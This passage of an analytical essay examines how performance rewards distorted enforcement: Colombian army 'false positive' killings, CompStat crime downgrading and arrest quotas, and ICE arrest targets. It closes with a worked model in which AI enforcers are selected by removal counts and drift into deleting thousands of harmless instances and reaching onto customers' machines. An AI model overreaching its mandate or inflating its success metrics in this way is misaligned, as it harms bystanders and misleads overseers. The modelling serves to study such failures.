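The model predicts that stronger rewards will produce more false positives where officers care more about their score and where courts are weaker. The army's growth made it possible to test the first prediction. The military nearly tripled in size within a decade and ran short of generals, so colonels took command of brigades that generals would once have led. These colonels still faced promotion to general, the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career.

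Acemoglu and colleagues measured the quality of each municipality's courts by the share of complaints against public officials from 1995 to 1999 that concerned judicial staff. A high share suggests a weak or corrupt judiciary. They then followed the municipalities from 2000 to 2010.

During the reward years, false positives rose more where colonels led a larger share of brigades, and also where courts were weaker. Neither difference existed in 2002, and both had disappeared by 2009, after the rewards ended.

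Real guerrilla deaths did not rise more where the courts were weak, which fits deliberate killing of civilians. If the civilians had died by accident in harder fighting, soldiers should have fought harder where courts were weak, since more of their accidents would have counted as successes, and more guerrillas would have died there.

False positives nearly vanished after 2008, even though colonels led twice as large a share of brigades as they had during the reward years. This makes it less likely that colonels were worse at controlling their troops regardless of the rewards.

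The estimates imply that deaths from false positives would have been about 6% lower if generals had led every brigade, and about 9.5% lower if every municipality had had courts as good as the best. Either change would have altered the number of real fighters killed by roughly 2% or less. Most of the ninefold rise therefore happened regardless of who was in command or how good the courts were, and a comparison between municipalities can't show how much of the rise the rewards caused. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that the rewards themselves mattered much more than the differences they could measure. The JEP's case against ten generals also suggests that the pressure reached well beyond ambitious colonels.

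The researchers state that their estimates "do not correspond to causal effects", because something else may have changed in the same places at the same time. They knew where each civilian died but not which brigade was responsible. Only 13 of the 158 commanders had led a brigade both as a colonel and as a general, too few to compare the same man at both ranks. The estimate for colonels also shrank when the researchers allowed each municipality its own trend, while the estimate for courts barely changed.

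They found no sign that the rewards improved security. Guerrilla attacks fell by two-thirds across the country, which a defender of Uribe's policy could fairly cite. But the fall was no greater where colonels led the brigades, and government attacks on armed groups became less frequent there compared with other places.

The courts got worse in those places, as the model predicts. Where colonels led every brigade, the share of complaints about judicial staff rose by about 1.5 percentage points more than where they led none. The average share was 7%. Acemoglu and colleagues are cautious about this result because a few extreme cases affected the comparison with earlier years. Complaints also can't show that officers caused the decline.

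Prosecutions provide more direct evidence. In April 2025 the JEP charged 28 retired officers and non-commissioned officers, including five generals, over at least 604 killings on the Caribbean coast. JEP's *Comunicado 47* (2025) describes a criminal plan that distorted the results and guaranteed impunity.

### A new general in Brigade XI

Colonel Luis Fernando Borja, who commanded a task force in Brigade XI in northern Colombia, confessed to 57 false positives. He said the brigade's commander, Colonel Peña Forero, wanted the brigade to rank first in rebels killed. According to Borja, Peña set targets for kills and advised subordinates on how to claim rewards for false positives, and men who missed their quota were forced out or transferred.

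Borja also falsified the reports himself. A record published by Rama Judicial, Colombia's judiciary, describes a fake radio message he sent to brigade headquarters in September 2007 to make a murder look like a lawful operation.

Then General Jorge Arturo Salgado took over the brigade. He investigated the large number of reported kills, found irregularities and dismissed Borja. Reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60.

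Acemoglu and colleagues date Salgado's arrival to November 2017, which looks like a misprint for 2007, since the newspaper article they cite appeared in 2016. Daugherty (2012), in *Ex-Colombian army colonel confesses to 50 extrajudicial killings*, reports that Borja took command of the task force in 2007, and he was in prison by 2011. If Salgado arrived in November 2007, the murders did not stop at once. Cast (2011), in *Army commander to serve 23 years for ‘false positive’ murder*, reports Borja's conviction for the February 2008 killing of a civilian.

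The drop in reported kills doesn't show how many of the 181 were murders, or whether the remaining 60 were all genuine. In 2008 the press revealed that soldiers had abducted and killed 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá, and the scandal was also reducing false positives throughout the country. Still, a fall of two-thirds after one commander began checking reports suggests that many of the earlier reports depended on nobody checking them.

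Acemoglu and colleagues quote the economist Canice Prendergast's rule that nobody should offer performance pay to a person who both diagnoses a problem and cures it. Colombian units decided who was a guerrilla and then collected the reward for killing him. An AI enforcer that both classifies programs and removes them would similarly supply its own evidence of success.

### What the court has done since

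Officers who fully admit their crimes to the JEP receive five to eight years of restricted liberty and restorative work, while those who deny them and lose at trial face up to 20 years in prison, according to NTN24's *Las víctimas aumentaron cuando la actividad de las guerrillas y paramilitares disminuía*.

Colombia's Special Jurisdiction for Peace first sentenced soldiers in September 2025. It gave twelve former officers five to eight years of reparation work for their part in 135 deaths, according to the International Center for Transitional Justice's *Colombian Court Ruling Sentences 12 Ex-Military Officers* (2025). That December, it sentenced retired Colonel Publio Hernán Mejía, who had denied his guilt, to 20 years for 72 killings. Swissinfo's *Un excoronel colombiano es condenado a 20 años por 72 asesinatos* describes him as one of the most decorated soldiers in the country.

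León Durán, whose battalion had the most kills in its brigade, at first denied responsibility and later admitted it. In June 2026 he received five years in prison for 31 killings. In November the court sentenced five former soldiers to between five and a half and six and a half years of restorative work for crimes against 35 victims in and around Dabeiba, in the north-west. Caracol Radio's *La JEP impone Sanciones Propias a cinco exmilitares por ‘falsos positivos’* (2026) reports that their testimony helped investigators recover 77 bodies from a cemetery there.

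Juan Carlos Figueroa, a retired colonel who had commanded the same battalion as Mejía, received a sanction of six years and three months in October 2026 for 38 killings in 2004 and 2005. His victims included a 13-year-old girl from the Wiwa people, according to Infobae's *Coronel (r) Juan Carlos Figueroa aceptó su responsabilidad en falsos positivos* (2026). Caracol Radio's *JEP impone sanción de 6 años y 3 meses* (2026) reports that the court also ordered the state to revoke his decorations for operational results. This correction came two decades too late to affect his career, which is why the miscredit rate has to be low when commanders decide whom to promote.

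## What did CompStat and arrest quotas do to policing?

In 1994 New York's police department built a management system, CompStat, around reducing reported crime, whereas the American and Colombian armies had tried to raise their body counts. This looks like a way out of the body-count problem because the public cares more about crime than about arrests. Police departments across the United States copied CompStat, and researchers have compared cities before and after they adopted it.

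### How CompStat works

William Bratton, then New York's police commissioner, described the department as a business whose profit was crime reduction. Under CompStat, analysts map recent crimes and look for patterns. *Making Sense of COMPSTAT* (Willis, Mastrofski and Weisburd, 2007) reports that precinct commanders went before the department's leaders twice a week to explain the crime in their areas and what they were doing about it. Commanders who answered badly risked stern criticism or removal.

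The pressure also reached lower ranks. Eckhouse (2020), in *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability*, describes mayors monitoring police chiefs, chiefs monitoring area commanders, and commanders monitoring officers on the street.

There were good reasons to supervise the police more closely. Officers mostly work unobserved, and sleeping on duty was common enough in New York to have its own slang term, "cooping". City Journal, published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, says that before CompStat the department's leaders received crime figures six months late and then did nothing with them.

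Willis and colleagues visited the police in Lowell, Minneapolis and Newark in 2000 and 2001 and concluded that all three departments had copied CompStat largely to appear progressive and successful. The departments put the most effort into the parts that gave that impression, and did less well at rigorously assessing their own performance.

### Two numbers that the police control

A precinct commander has little control over how many robberies people commit in a month, but his officers decide how to record each one and how many people to arrest for minor offences. Commanders who have to report progress every few weeks therefore have a reason to push recorded crime down and arrests up.

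Eckhouse cites newspaper and magazine investigations that found police downgrading serious crimes in their records. The Los Angeles department had misclassified nearly 1,200 violent crimes as minor incidents. Chicago police hid homicides by recording suspicious deaths as non-criminal. In one case, a woman's naked body was found in an abandoned warehouse with evidence that someone had gagged her and tied her to a chair.

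In 2002, New York police recorded a string of sexual assaults in one neighbourhood as criminal trespass or other misdemeanours. Over two months the attacker grew bolder, and nobody noticed the pattern until he confessed and a detective looked back through the precinct's complaints. CompStat was supposed to reveal this kind of pattern, but pressure to report less crime had led police to misclassify the attacks.

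The best-known evidence of pressure to make arrests comes from Adrian Schoolcraft, a New York patrol officer who secretly taped meetings at his precinct. Eckhouse recounts that on the tapes, supervisors gave patrol officers quotas for arrests and citations. The recordings come from one precinct, so we can't tell from them how common such quotas were, but they don't depend on anyone's memory, unlike most of the evidence about body counts in Vietnam.

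### Why slow work looks like idleness

Eckhouse explains both kinds of distortion with a model of an officer and a supervisor. The supervisor decides how closely to monitor the officer, who then chooses how to spend the time:

- Shirking is worth y_s to the officer, who likes it best when nobody is checking.
- Guaranteed work, such as arresting people for drug possession, always produces a visible result and is worth y_g.
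- Long-term work, such as cultivating informants or investigating a complicated case, is worth y_l on average. It succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the officer with nothing to show.

The supervisor checks with probability m and imposes a penalty z on an officer who has nothing to show. Someone who slept through the shift has nothing to show, and neither does a detective whose investigation hasn't paid off yet. The supervisor can't tell them apart, so the officer's payoffs are:

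shirking = y_s − mz

long-term work = y_l − (1 − p)mz

guaranteed work = y_g

Closer monitoring or harsher penalties raise mz, the expected penalty. This reduces the payoff from shirking the most, but it also reduces the payoff from long-term work and leaves the payoff from guaranteed work unchanged. The officer prefers long-term to guaranteed work only if y_l − y_g is greater than (1 − p)mz.

In the invented example below, y_s is 10, y_l is 8 and y_g is 6, so an unmonitored officer would rather do long-term work than make minor arrests.

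| Expected penalty (mz) | Shirking | Long-term work, 25% chance of success | Long-term work, 75% chance of success | Guaranteed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.75 | 7.25 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.25 | 6.75 | 6 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.25 | 5.75 | 6 |

If the long-term project has a 25% chance of success, the officer goes straight from shirking to making minor arrests as the penalty rises. If it has a 75% chance, moderate monitoring leads him to take on the project, but heavy monitoring leads him to make minor arrests instead. With these payoffs, no amount of monitoring produces long-term work unless the chance of success is above one half.

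So a department can end up with minor arrests even when both the supervisor and the officer prefer long-term work. Eckhouse suggests hiring officers who care strongly about the long-term goals, but the model shows how strongly they would have to care.

Falsifying a record is also guaranteed to improve the figures immediately. Police sometimes face consequences when journalists or investigators find out, but only long after the CompStat meeting.

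The same confusion could arise with AI enforcers. Suppose an AI variant spends a week tracing a rogue program back to the system that launched it. On a weekly dashboard of removals, it would look the same as a variant that had stopped working.

### What changed in 47 cities

Eckhouse tested the model on 47 police departments in large American cities, using FBI data from 1990 to 2013. She compared each city before and after it adopted CompStat or a similar system, and allowed for changes that affected all the cities in a given year. The median adoption date was 2003, long after New York's.

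The table gives her estimates of the change after adoption, controlling for population and racial composition. An estimate less than about twice its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, could easily be due to chance.

| | Change after CompStat | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Minor arrests per city per year | +20,177 | 5,355 |
| Minor arrests, leaving out New York | +3,581 | 1,706 |
| Arrests for serious crimes, leaving out New York | +93 | 669 |
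| Serious crimes reported per city per year | −114 | 3,194 |
| Share of rape reports marked "unfounded" | +1.6 points | 0.5 |
| Share of car theft reports marked "unfounded" | +0.3 points | 0.3 |
| Share of murder reports marked "unfounded" | −0.7 points | 0.5 |

Minor arrests here are arrests for offences outside the FBI's list of major crimes. Most of these offences are things like drug possession, vandalism and drunkenness, but they also include fraud, simple assault and weapons charges, which many people would want the police to pursue.

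The estimate of about 3,500 is the better guide to CompStat's effect in an ordinary large city, because New York is big enough to dominate the average. It equals about 12% of the median city's minor arrests in a year. But its standard error is large, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from a few hundred arrests to nearly seven thousand. The share of arrests for minor offences also rose by about one percentage point, and that estimate hardly changed when Eckhouse left out New York.

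Eckhouse measured manipulation by how often police marked reports "unfounded", meaning that they concluded the crime never happened. The FBI records how often they do this, whereas when police downgrade a burglary to trespass, the national data contain only the trespass. Eckhouse argues that the common but mistaken belief that rape reports are often false gives police an excuse to mark rape reports, especially, as unfounded. On average, the cities marked 6.8% of rape reports this way. After cities adopted CompStat, the share rose by 1.6 to 2 percentage points, depending on the controls, or about a quarter.

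Better record-keeping could also produce such a rise, so Eckhouse ran a placebo test, which checks whether an effect appears where the theory predicts none. People sometimes falsely report stolen cars to claim insurance, and police mark about 5% of murder reports as unfounded. If departments had become more careful, the shares of car theft and murder reports marked unfounded should have changed too, and neither clearly did. Eckhouse describes the placebo estimates as ten times smaller than the estimate for rape, but in her own figures they are between a fifth and two-fifths of its size. The test is therefore less decisive than she suggests, though it still supports her conclusion.

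Reported serious crime didn't fall measurably in cities that adopted CompStat. If police in those cities were hiding some crimes, the figures should make CompStat look more effective than it was. But the standard error is over 3,000 crimes per city per year, so CompStat may still have had a modest effect.

After CompStat, police records showed a larger share of serious crimes solved, but for rape, more than half of the improvement came from marking more reports as unfounded.

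Eckhouse acknowledges that something else might have changed in the same cities at the same time, such as the election of a mayor who wanted tougher policing. She found no unusual crime trends in the years before adoption. Newspaper reports of adoption were mostly short and factual, which suggests that most cities treated CompStat as new technology.

### Did crime fall elsewhere?

Pasha, Kroll and Ash studied small and medium-sized American cities over 14 years and found that CompStat was associated with some reduction in crime, though the size varied by type of crime. They also found that it raised the risk of arrest for Black people, especially Black juveniles. This could happen without anyone in a CompStat meeting asking for it, because the meetings tracked crime and not who was arrested.

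The two studies disagree about crime, possibly because smaller cities respond differently, as a few extra patrols can matter more there. Another possible reason is that some of the reduction might have happened anyway, since Pasha and colleagues report signs that the cities that adopted CompStat were already following a different trend. The evidence that CompStat changed whom the police arrest is stronger than the evidence that it reduced crime.

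The strongest evidence for CompStat comes from New York. City Journal credits it with a 77% fall in crime, and reports the same fall in homicides, which are much harder to hide than thefts. Two researchers at the US Justice Department found in 2003 that New York's figures matched a national survey of crime victims more closely after CompStat began. City Journal also argues that if police had been downgrading felonies to misdemeanours, recorded misdemeanours should have risen, but they fell.

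These arguments make it very unlikely that the fall in crime was mostly invented. City Journal goes too far in claiming that nobody has ever suggested homicides can be hidden, given what reporters later found in Chicago, but no department could hide most of its murders for 15 years. The argument that CompStat caused the fall is weaker. City Journal notes that many other police agencies also saw crime fall in the 1990s, but argues that New York's fall lasted longer. That is some evidence for CompStat, but it comes from one city that differed from the others in many ways.

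### What the retired commanders knew

The criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman sent 1,200 anonymous questionnaires to retired New York commanders. City Journal, which attacked the survey, reports that 157 of 309 respondents from the CompStat era knew of changes to crime reports. More than half of those who judged the ethics of the changes called them highly unethical.

City Journal makes several fair objections to the survey. Respondents weren't asked whether they had seen the changes themselves or only heard about them, so many could have been describing the same few scandals. Some may have retired in 1996 and known little about later practice. The captains' union, which had reason to dislike CompStat, paid for the study.

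The survey asked retired commanders to rate out of ten how strongly the department demanded honest crime statistics. Those who retired before 1995 gave an average of 7.18, and those who retired later gave 6.52. The difference is small, and the two groups may have used the scale differently. Like Kinnard's survey of generals, this one shows that many insiders knew of manipulation, but it does not measure how much there was.

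The department also audited its own counts extensively, which neither the US Army nor the Colombian army did. It audited 29,277 crime reports in 1999 and 47,510 in 2009, and the share it found misclassified fell from 4.4% in 2000 to 1.5% in 2009. Auditors checked each precinct twice a year. If they suspected a precinct, they could examine up to 5,000 of its reports and interview victims again. Since 2002 they had confirmed 11 cases of intentional misreporting, and four commanding officers had lost their commands.

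These audits probably lowered the miscredit rate. But 11 confirmed cases are hard to reconcile with half of the commanders knowing about altered reports. Either the 11 cases were very well known, or the auditors missed many others. Auditors who work from reports on file can catch a burglary recorded as trespass, but would struggle to find one that an officer persuaded the victim not to report.

The audits also looked at only one of the two numbers. A pointless arrest for smoking marijuana on a street corner is recorded accurately, so an auditor has nothing to correct. *Measuring What Matters*, a paper on police reform, argues that departments track crime closely but rarely analyse the harm that policing does, and calls the result a cost-benefit analysis that includes only the benefits. Eckhouse lists some of the harms of a minor arrest, such as lost jobs, harsher sentences later, and neighbours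 who stop calling the police.

### Quotas

A quota sets a minimum number of arrests that an officer or unit must make. Ranking units by arrests rewards those that make the most, but a quota also puts pressure on units that would have been content to finish last. The quota doesn't depend on how many suitable targets there are, so when these run out, officers have to lower their threshold for making an arrest or accept the consequences of missing it.

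For this reason, police forces rarely admit to having quotas. Techdirt's *ICE Officers Admit To Arrest Quotas During Court Testimony* (2026) describes quotas as presumptively illegal in the United States and says that agencies prefer terms such as "performance goals". The name matters less than whether officers lose something by missing the target. Punishing bad arrests is an obvious remedy, but officers may respond to strict complaint rules by withdrawing from police work.

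### The target for immigration arrests

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people who are in the country without permission, has reportedly had daily targets since January 2025, when Donald Trump began his second term. The figures come mostly from press reports citing unnamed officials.

| | Reported target per day | Actual arrests per day |
|---|---|---|
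| Before January 2025 | none reported | about 300 |
| January 2025 | 75 per field office, or at least 1,200 to 1,500 nationally | |
| May 2025 | 3,000 | |
| Early 2026 | about 1,000 | |
| July 2026 | close to 2,000 | about 1,600 |
| October 2026 | 3,000 | |

The January 2025 target comes from a Washington Post report, summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which said managers would be "held accountable" for missing it. The next month ICE reassigned two senior officials, reportedly because arrests and deportations were too slow. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Immigration Officials Set Target of 3,000 Arrests a Day* (2025) traces the higher target to a meeting led by Stephen Miller, a senior adviser to Trump, and Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security. Some senior officials left the meeting worried that they would lose their posts or have to relocate if they missed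 the target.

At the end of May, senior ICE managers sent emails urging officers to "turn the creative knob up to 11", according to a Texas Standard interview with José Olivares, who reported on the emails for *The Guardian*. IBTimes UK's *Trump Admin Plans Major ICE Shake-Up* reports that when arrests still fell short, officials planned to reassign as many as a dozen field office directors, which would have affected about half of ICE's 25 regional offices.

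The government denies that this is a quota. In July 2025 the Justice Department told an appeals court that "no such goal has been set as a matter of policy" and that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs ICE, had neither issued nor received such a directive. Bloomberg Government's *White House Denies 3,000-a-Day Arrest Target as Court Limits ICE* (2025) reports both this denial and Miller's earlier statement on Fox News that the administration was looking to set a minimum of 3,000 arrests a day. Tom Homan, Trump's border adviser, also said there was no quota, but that 3,000 was not enough.

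Sworn testimony supports the reports more than the denials. At a hearing in Oregon in December 2025, an ICE officer identified only as JB testified that his team had received a verbal order to target eight arrests a day. The government's lawyer objected to the word "quota", and the judge overruled the objection. JB was describing only one team. His account is compatible with the Justice Department's claim that no policy existed, but a verbal order would put the same pressure on a team as a written policy.

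ICE roughly doubled its arrest quota to almost 2,000 in July 2026, according to a New York Times report relayed by BET's *This Week, ICE 'Quietly' Doubled Its Arrest Quota*. The Times also reported, according to Common Dreams, that ICE had orders to assign 80% of its officers to arrest operations, which leaves fewer officers for slower work.

CNN then reported that on 6 October ICE commanders had verbally told agents to return to 3,000 arrests a day, or 19,000 a week to allow for quieter weekends. MundoNow's *ICE Seeks More Arrests* (2026) reports that officials called these figures operational goals. In The Daily Beast's *Secret Order to ICE Agents Revealed as Republicans Panic*, a DHS spokesperson said, "There are NO quotas on arrests".

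ICE has never averaged 3,000 arrests a day over a month. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration says ICE deportations, arrests hit all-time highs in FY26* reports DHS totals of 43,900 in June 2026, 50,208 in July, 50,925 in August and more than 48,000 in September. August, the highest month, averaged about 1,640 a day. That is still more than five times the rate before 2025, so the pressure, or the money and staff that came with it, clearly raised the number of arrests.

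### Who was arrested

Trump campaigned on removing criminals, whom his officials call "the worst of the worst". The records that show whether ICE did so come from the Deportation Data Project, whose academics obtained them through freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits. Uno TV's *Deportaciones en 2026* compares the first seven months of 2025 and 2026. The 2025 total is calculated from the reported 75% increase.

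| | January–July 2025 | January–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ICE arrests | about 144,000 | 252,652 |
| People with no criminal conviction or pending charge | 28% | 43% |
| Arrests on the street or in the community | 63,211 | 119,407 |
| Arrests by local police under agreements with ICE | 3,245 | 31,092 |
| Requests to jails to hold someone with no conviction or charge | 8,188 | 31,193 |
| Requests to jails to hold someone with a violent conviction | about 3,300 | about 3,300 |

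Of the roughly 108,000 extra arrests in 2026, about 68,000, or nearly two-thirds, were of people with no conviction or charge. But ICE asked jails to hold about as many people with violent convictions as it had in earlier years. The number of such people in jails was limited, and a higher target didn't increase it.

Even in 2026, only 28% of those arrested had a criminal conviction. Another 29% or so had pending charges, and some of those people will turn out to be innocent. The convictions ranged from murder to drunk driving.

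The shift was sharpest in July 2026, when the reported target doubled. More than half of the people ICE arrested that month had no criminal record, according to a Washington Post analysis published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). KYMA's *Federal data shows ICE averaged more than 1,500 arrests per day* (2026) reports that more than 800 people a day were arrested only for civil immigration violations. The share with a violent conviction fell below 4%, according to the New York Times analysis quoted in beSpacific's *ICE Arrests Soar as People With No Criminal Record Are Increasingly Targeted* (2026).

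The first half of 2025 is a poor baseline because the new administration was in office for almost all of it and had already set targets, so a comparison with 2024 would probably show a larger change. Blair and Hausman (2026), in *Immigration Enforcement in the First Nine Months of the Second Trump Administration*, found that ICE arrests quadrupled over those nine months and street arrests rose more than elevenfold. Across Trump's first year, 36.5% of those arrested had convictions and about a third had neither a conviction nor a charge, according to an analysis in Roll Call (2026). The share with convictions was even lower in the first seven months of 2026.

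Some of the new arrests were also very easy to make because the families kept their appointments with the authorities, which makes arresting them guaranteed work in Eckhouse's terms. ICE arrested 4,752 people under 18 in the first seven months of 2026, of whom 98% had no conviction or charge. Of these, 1,758 were in a programme that lets families live at home if they report regularly to the authorities, and 924 had an appointment at an ICE office.

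### Quota or policy?

The government can reasonably point out that being in the United States without permission is enough to make someone deportable, whatever their criminal record. According to MundoNow's *ICE Breaks Arrest Record as Thousands Detained Without Criminal Histories* (2026), Markwayne Mullin, who succeeded Noem, said he didn't care whether the people ICE arrested had a criminal history, and Homan acknowledged that about half of those detained were not criminals. If the mandate is to remove everyone who can legally be removed, many of these arrests were correct.

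The precision of ICE's arrests therefore depends heavily on who counts as a correct target. Measured against the promise to target criminals, precision fell in 2026, to 57% if pending charges count and 28% if they don't. It could be much higher if the target is anyone without a legal right to stay, though the records don't show how many of those arrested will turn out to have that right. Only a fifth of those with no conviction or charge already had a deportation order when ICE arrested them. An owner of AI enforcers could make their precision look higher in the same way, by widening the definition of "rogue" after the variants had run out of dangerous targets.

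The data also can't separate the effect of the target from those of other changes. ICE doubled its staff, received billions of dollars in new funding and got far more help from local police, and the administration took away many people's legal status, which let ICE arrest them. An agency with the same resources and no target would also have arrested more people without criminal records. But the reported threats to managers, the order to JB's team and the diversion of officers to arrest work suggest that the target itself mattered.

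JB also described Elite, an app his team used to find people to arrest. It works like a map, showing how many people with an "immigration nexus" are thought to be in an area. Another officer testified that the term could cover any past contact with immigration officials, which could include naturalised US citizens. JB said the app could be wrong about where someone lived even when it gave an address a confidence rating of 100%. A team that needs eight arrests by the end of the day has little reason to discount what the app shows.

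Officials and their critics also disagree about the basic figures. DHS has claimed that 70% of the people ICE arrests have criminal histories, counting both convictions and pending charges. In the Deportation Data Project's records, the combined share was 57% for January to July 2026. When the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published leaked data showing that nearly three-quarters of detainees had no conviction, a DHS official called the figures "made up". Cato says later records confirmed its figures, according to The Week.

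In November 2026 DHS announced that ICE had made more than 491,000 arrests and 483,200 deportations in the year to September, both record highs. The Los Angeles Times' *ICE reports record immigration arrests and deportations* (2026) notes that the announcement left out how many of the people deported had criminal records. Only about a quarter of those deported in July did.

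## Why does picking the highest scorer produce overreach without any intent to cheat?

The Colombian officers who staged kills wanted promotion, and the New York supervisors who set arrest quotas had commanders to satisfy. An AI enforcer may have no such motives, and may not know that the company ranks it by removals. The company can still end up with enforcers that overreach, simply because it uses the ranking to decide which variants to keep.

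### Incentives and selection

An incentive changes what an agent tries to do, while selection changes which agents remain. The two are easy to confuse because they often produce the same result. A firm that starts paying commission may sell more because its staff work harder, or because weak salespeople leave and good ones apply.

Economists have studied both effects in people. Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) examined Safelite Glass, an American company that switched to paying workers by the piece. Output per worker rose by 44%, and profits also rose. Lazear's theory predicted that workers would produce more and that the firm would attract abler ones. Dohmen and Falk (2011) found higher output under pay by results than under fixed pay, largely because more productive people chose it. According to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, the two kinds of pay also attracted people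 with different attitudes to risk. Employers who wanted productive workers would therefore also have got workers with a different attitude to risk, without asking for it.

Even weak rewards can affect who takes a job. In *Output-Based Pay*, Lazear (2003) imagines a pyjama maker that is considering selling lingerie and needs a manager who knows that market. If it offers managers their usual wage plus a share of the profits, only those who expect a profit will accept. A share close to zero sorts managers as well as a large one. In the Colombian model, by contrast, doubling the rewards doubled the effort officers put into murder.

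When a company chooses among enforcers, the variants rank in the same order whether it makes ten new copies of the winner or a thousand.

*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) lists Darwin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, the variation must affect survival or reproduction, and offspring must inherit it. Enforcers that a company ranks and copies meet all three.

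### Three thresholds on one network

Suppose a network runs 1,000,000 AI instances, 100 of them rogue. An enforcer gives each instance a suspicion score. The scores of harmless instances follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The scores of rogue instances have the same spread but a mean of 3. The variants compute the same scores and differ only in their threshold.

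| Threshold | Rogue instances removed | Harmless instances removed | Enforcement count | Precision | Recorded successes if checkers miss 1% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 33% | 16.2 |
| 3 | 50 | 1,350 | 1,400 | 3.6% | 63.5 |
| 2 | 84 | 22,700 | 22,800 | 0.4% | 311.6 |

The variant with a threshold of 2 wins easily on removals. A perfect enforcer that removed all 100 rogue instances and nothing else would score 100 and lose to an ordinary variant with a threshold of 3.7.

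Verifying every removal and counting only the rogue instances doesn't prevent overreach. The variant with a threshold of 2 still wins, by 84 to 50 to 16, because lowering the threshold always catches at least as many rogue instances, and the count leaves out the 22,700 harmless ones removed with them. In the Colombian model, a miscredit rate (α) of zero removed the motive for murder because staging a kill took effort. An enforcer needs no extra effort to act on weaker suspicion, so even perfect verification doesn't protect harmless instances if errors carry no penalty.

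Imperfect verification makes this worse. If checkers wrongly accept 1% of false removals as successes (α = 0.01), the variant with a threshold of 2 has about 312 recorded successes, of which 227 are harmless instances. Nearly three-quarters of its recorded successes are false, even though the audit catches 99% of errors, because the variant makes so many errors.

### How much an error has to cost

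Suppose the company gives one point for each rogue instance removed and deducts a charge, c, for each harmless one. Let t be the threshold and Q(x) the share of a standard bell curve that lies above x. Then:

score = 100·Q(t − 3) − c·999,900·Q(t)

Lowering the threshold slightly removes a few more instances of both kinds, in proportion to the heights of the two bell curves at t. If φ is the height of the standard curve, the best threshold is where the gain from the extra rogue instances equals the charge for the extra harmless ones:

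100·φ(t − 3) = c·999,900·φ(t)

Since φ(x) is proportional to e^(−x²/2), dividing one height by the other gives φ(t − 3)/φ(t) = e^(3t − 4.5). Therefore:

e^(3t − 4.5) = 9,999c

t = 1.5 + ln(9,999c)/3

With a charge of 0.01 for each harmless instance removed, the best threshold is about 3.04. The enforcer removes about 49 rogue and 1,200 harmless instances, and scores 37. A threshold of 4 scores 16, and a threshold of 2 scores −143. Setting the charge at 0.01 means accepting up to 100 more harmless removals to catch one more rogue instance. As the charge c approaches zero, the best threshold falls without limit, which is why the verified count failed.

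Miscredited errors weaken the charge. If a share α of false removals each earn a point, the score becomes:

score = rogue removed − (c − α) × harmless removed

The charge must therefore exceed α. If both are 0.01, they cancel out and the lowest threshold again scores highest. A charge of 0.011 is barely enough to produce a best threshold, and that threshold, 2.27, is a poor one because the enforcer removes about 11,700 harmless instances. The company would need to charge 0.02 to bring the best threshold back to 3.04.

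This assumes that the company can spread the charge over all false removals, including those it never discovers. If it can charge only for the errors it finds, the charge on each must exceed α/(1 − α). That makes little difference when α is 0.01, but when α is 0.8, the figure used for weak courts in the Colombian example, the charge for each discovered error must exceed four points.

A large penalty for errors makes the enforcer miss more rogue instances. With a penalty of one point per error, the best threshold is 4.57, and the enforcer catches only about six of the 100 rogue instances. The organisers of a real contest who deduct points for false alarms also have to decide how many missed threats they will accept.

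The charge also doesn't prevent every kind of overreach. Suppose the variant that follows suspects onto customers' machines finds another million instances there, 100 of them rogue. At the same threshold, it removes twice as many rogue and harmless instances, so its score doubles from 37 to about 73. A company would notice the overreach only if it recorded where each removal took place.

### Four rounds of selection

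Now suppose the company starts with many variants whose thresholds form a bell curve around 4, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each round, the staff keep the 10% with the most removals. These have the lowest thresholds, since a lower threshold always removes more. The staff then make new variants by adjusting the survivors' thresholds at random, up as often as down, until the standard deviation is again 0.3 around the survivors' average.

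The lowest tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations below the mean. The average threshold therefore falls by 1.755 × 0.3, or about 0.53, in each round.

| Round | Average threshold | Rogue instances removed | Harmless instances removed | Score with a charge of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.00 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.47 | 32 | 257 | 29 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 52 | 1,600 | 36 |
| 3 | 2.42 | 72 | 7,700 | −6 |
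| 4 | 1.89 | 87 | 29,100 | −205 |

The figures are for a variant with the average threshold. The average number of false removals across all variants is somewhat higher, about 35,000 after round four, because the loosest variants add more errors than the strictest ones avoid.

No variant tried to raise its count, and none changed its behaviour. The staff's random adjustments were as likely to make a variant stricter as looser, but the ranking always eliminated the stricter ones.

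The ranking works for the first two rounds. The enforcers catch three times as many rogue instances, and the score with a charge more than doubles. A company that honestly checked the results after two rounds would have good reason to continue, and would then do serious damage in the next two.

The example depends on several assumptions:

- The network is the same each round, with new instances replacing those removed, and rogue AI doesn't adapt.
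- There are enough variants for the bell curve to be a fair description, and luck has little effect on their ranking.
- Thresholds can fall as far as selection takes them.
- Staff look only at removals, and complaints don't reach them.

The last assumption is the least realistic. A company that deleted 29,000 harmless instances would hear from angry owners, and their complaints would act as a penalty. But complaints might not arrive until round three or four, and owners of small or unimportant programs may not notice the deletions. Some enforcers would also operate where owners have no one to complain to, as a hunter/killer AI loose on the internet might.

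Slower selection only delays the problem. If the staff kept the best half each round, the average threshold would fall by 0.24 a round and reach 1.9 in about nine rounds. If they kept the best tenth but made smaller adjustments, with a spread of 0.1, it would reach 1.9 in twelve rounds. If the score instead included a penalty of 0.01 on false removals and no miscredited errors, the average would fall from 4 and settle near 3.04.

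### Honest laboratories

Smaldino and McElreath found the same pattern in a model of science, which they built to explain why poor research methods persist despite decades of advice on improving them. Their simulation has 100 laboratories whose scientists never cheat. The laboratories test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true, and can publish new findings only if they are positive.

Each laboratory has a power, W, which is the chance that its methods detect a true effect, and a level of effort, e. Its false positive rate is:

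false positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

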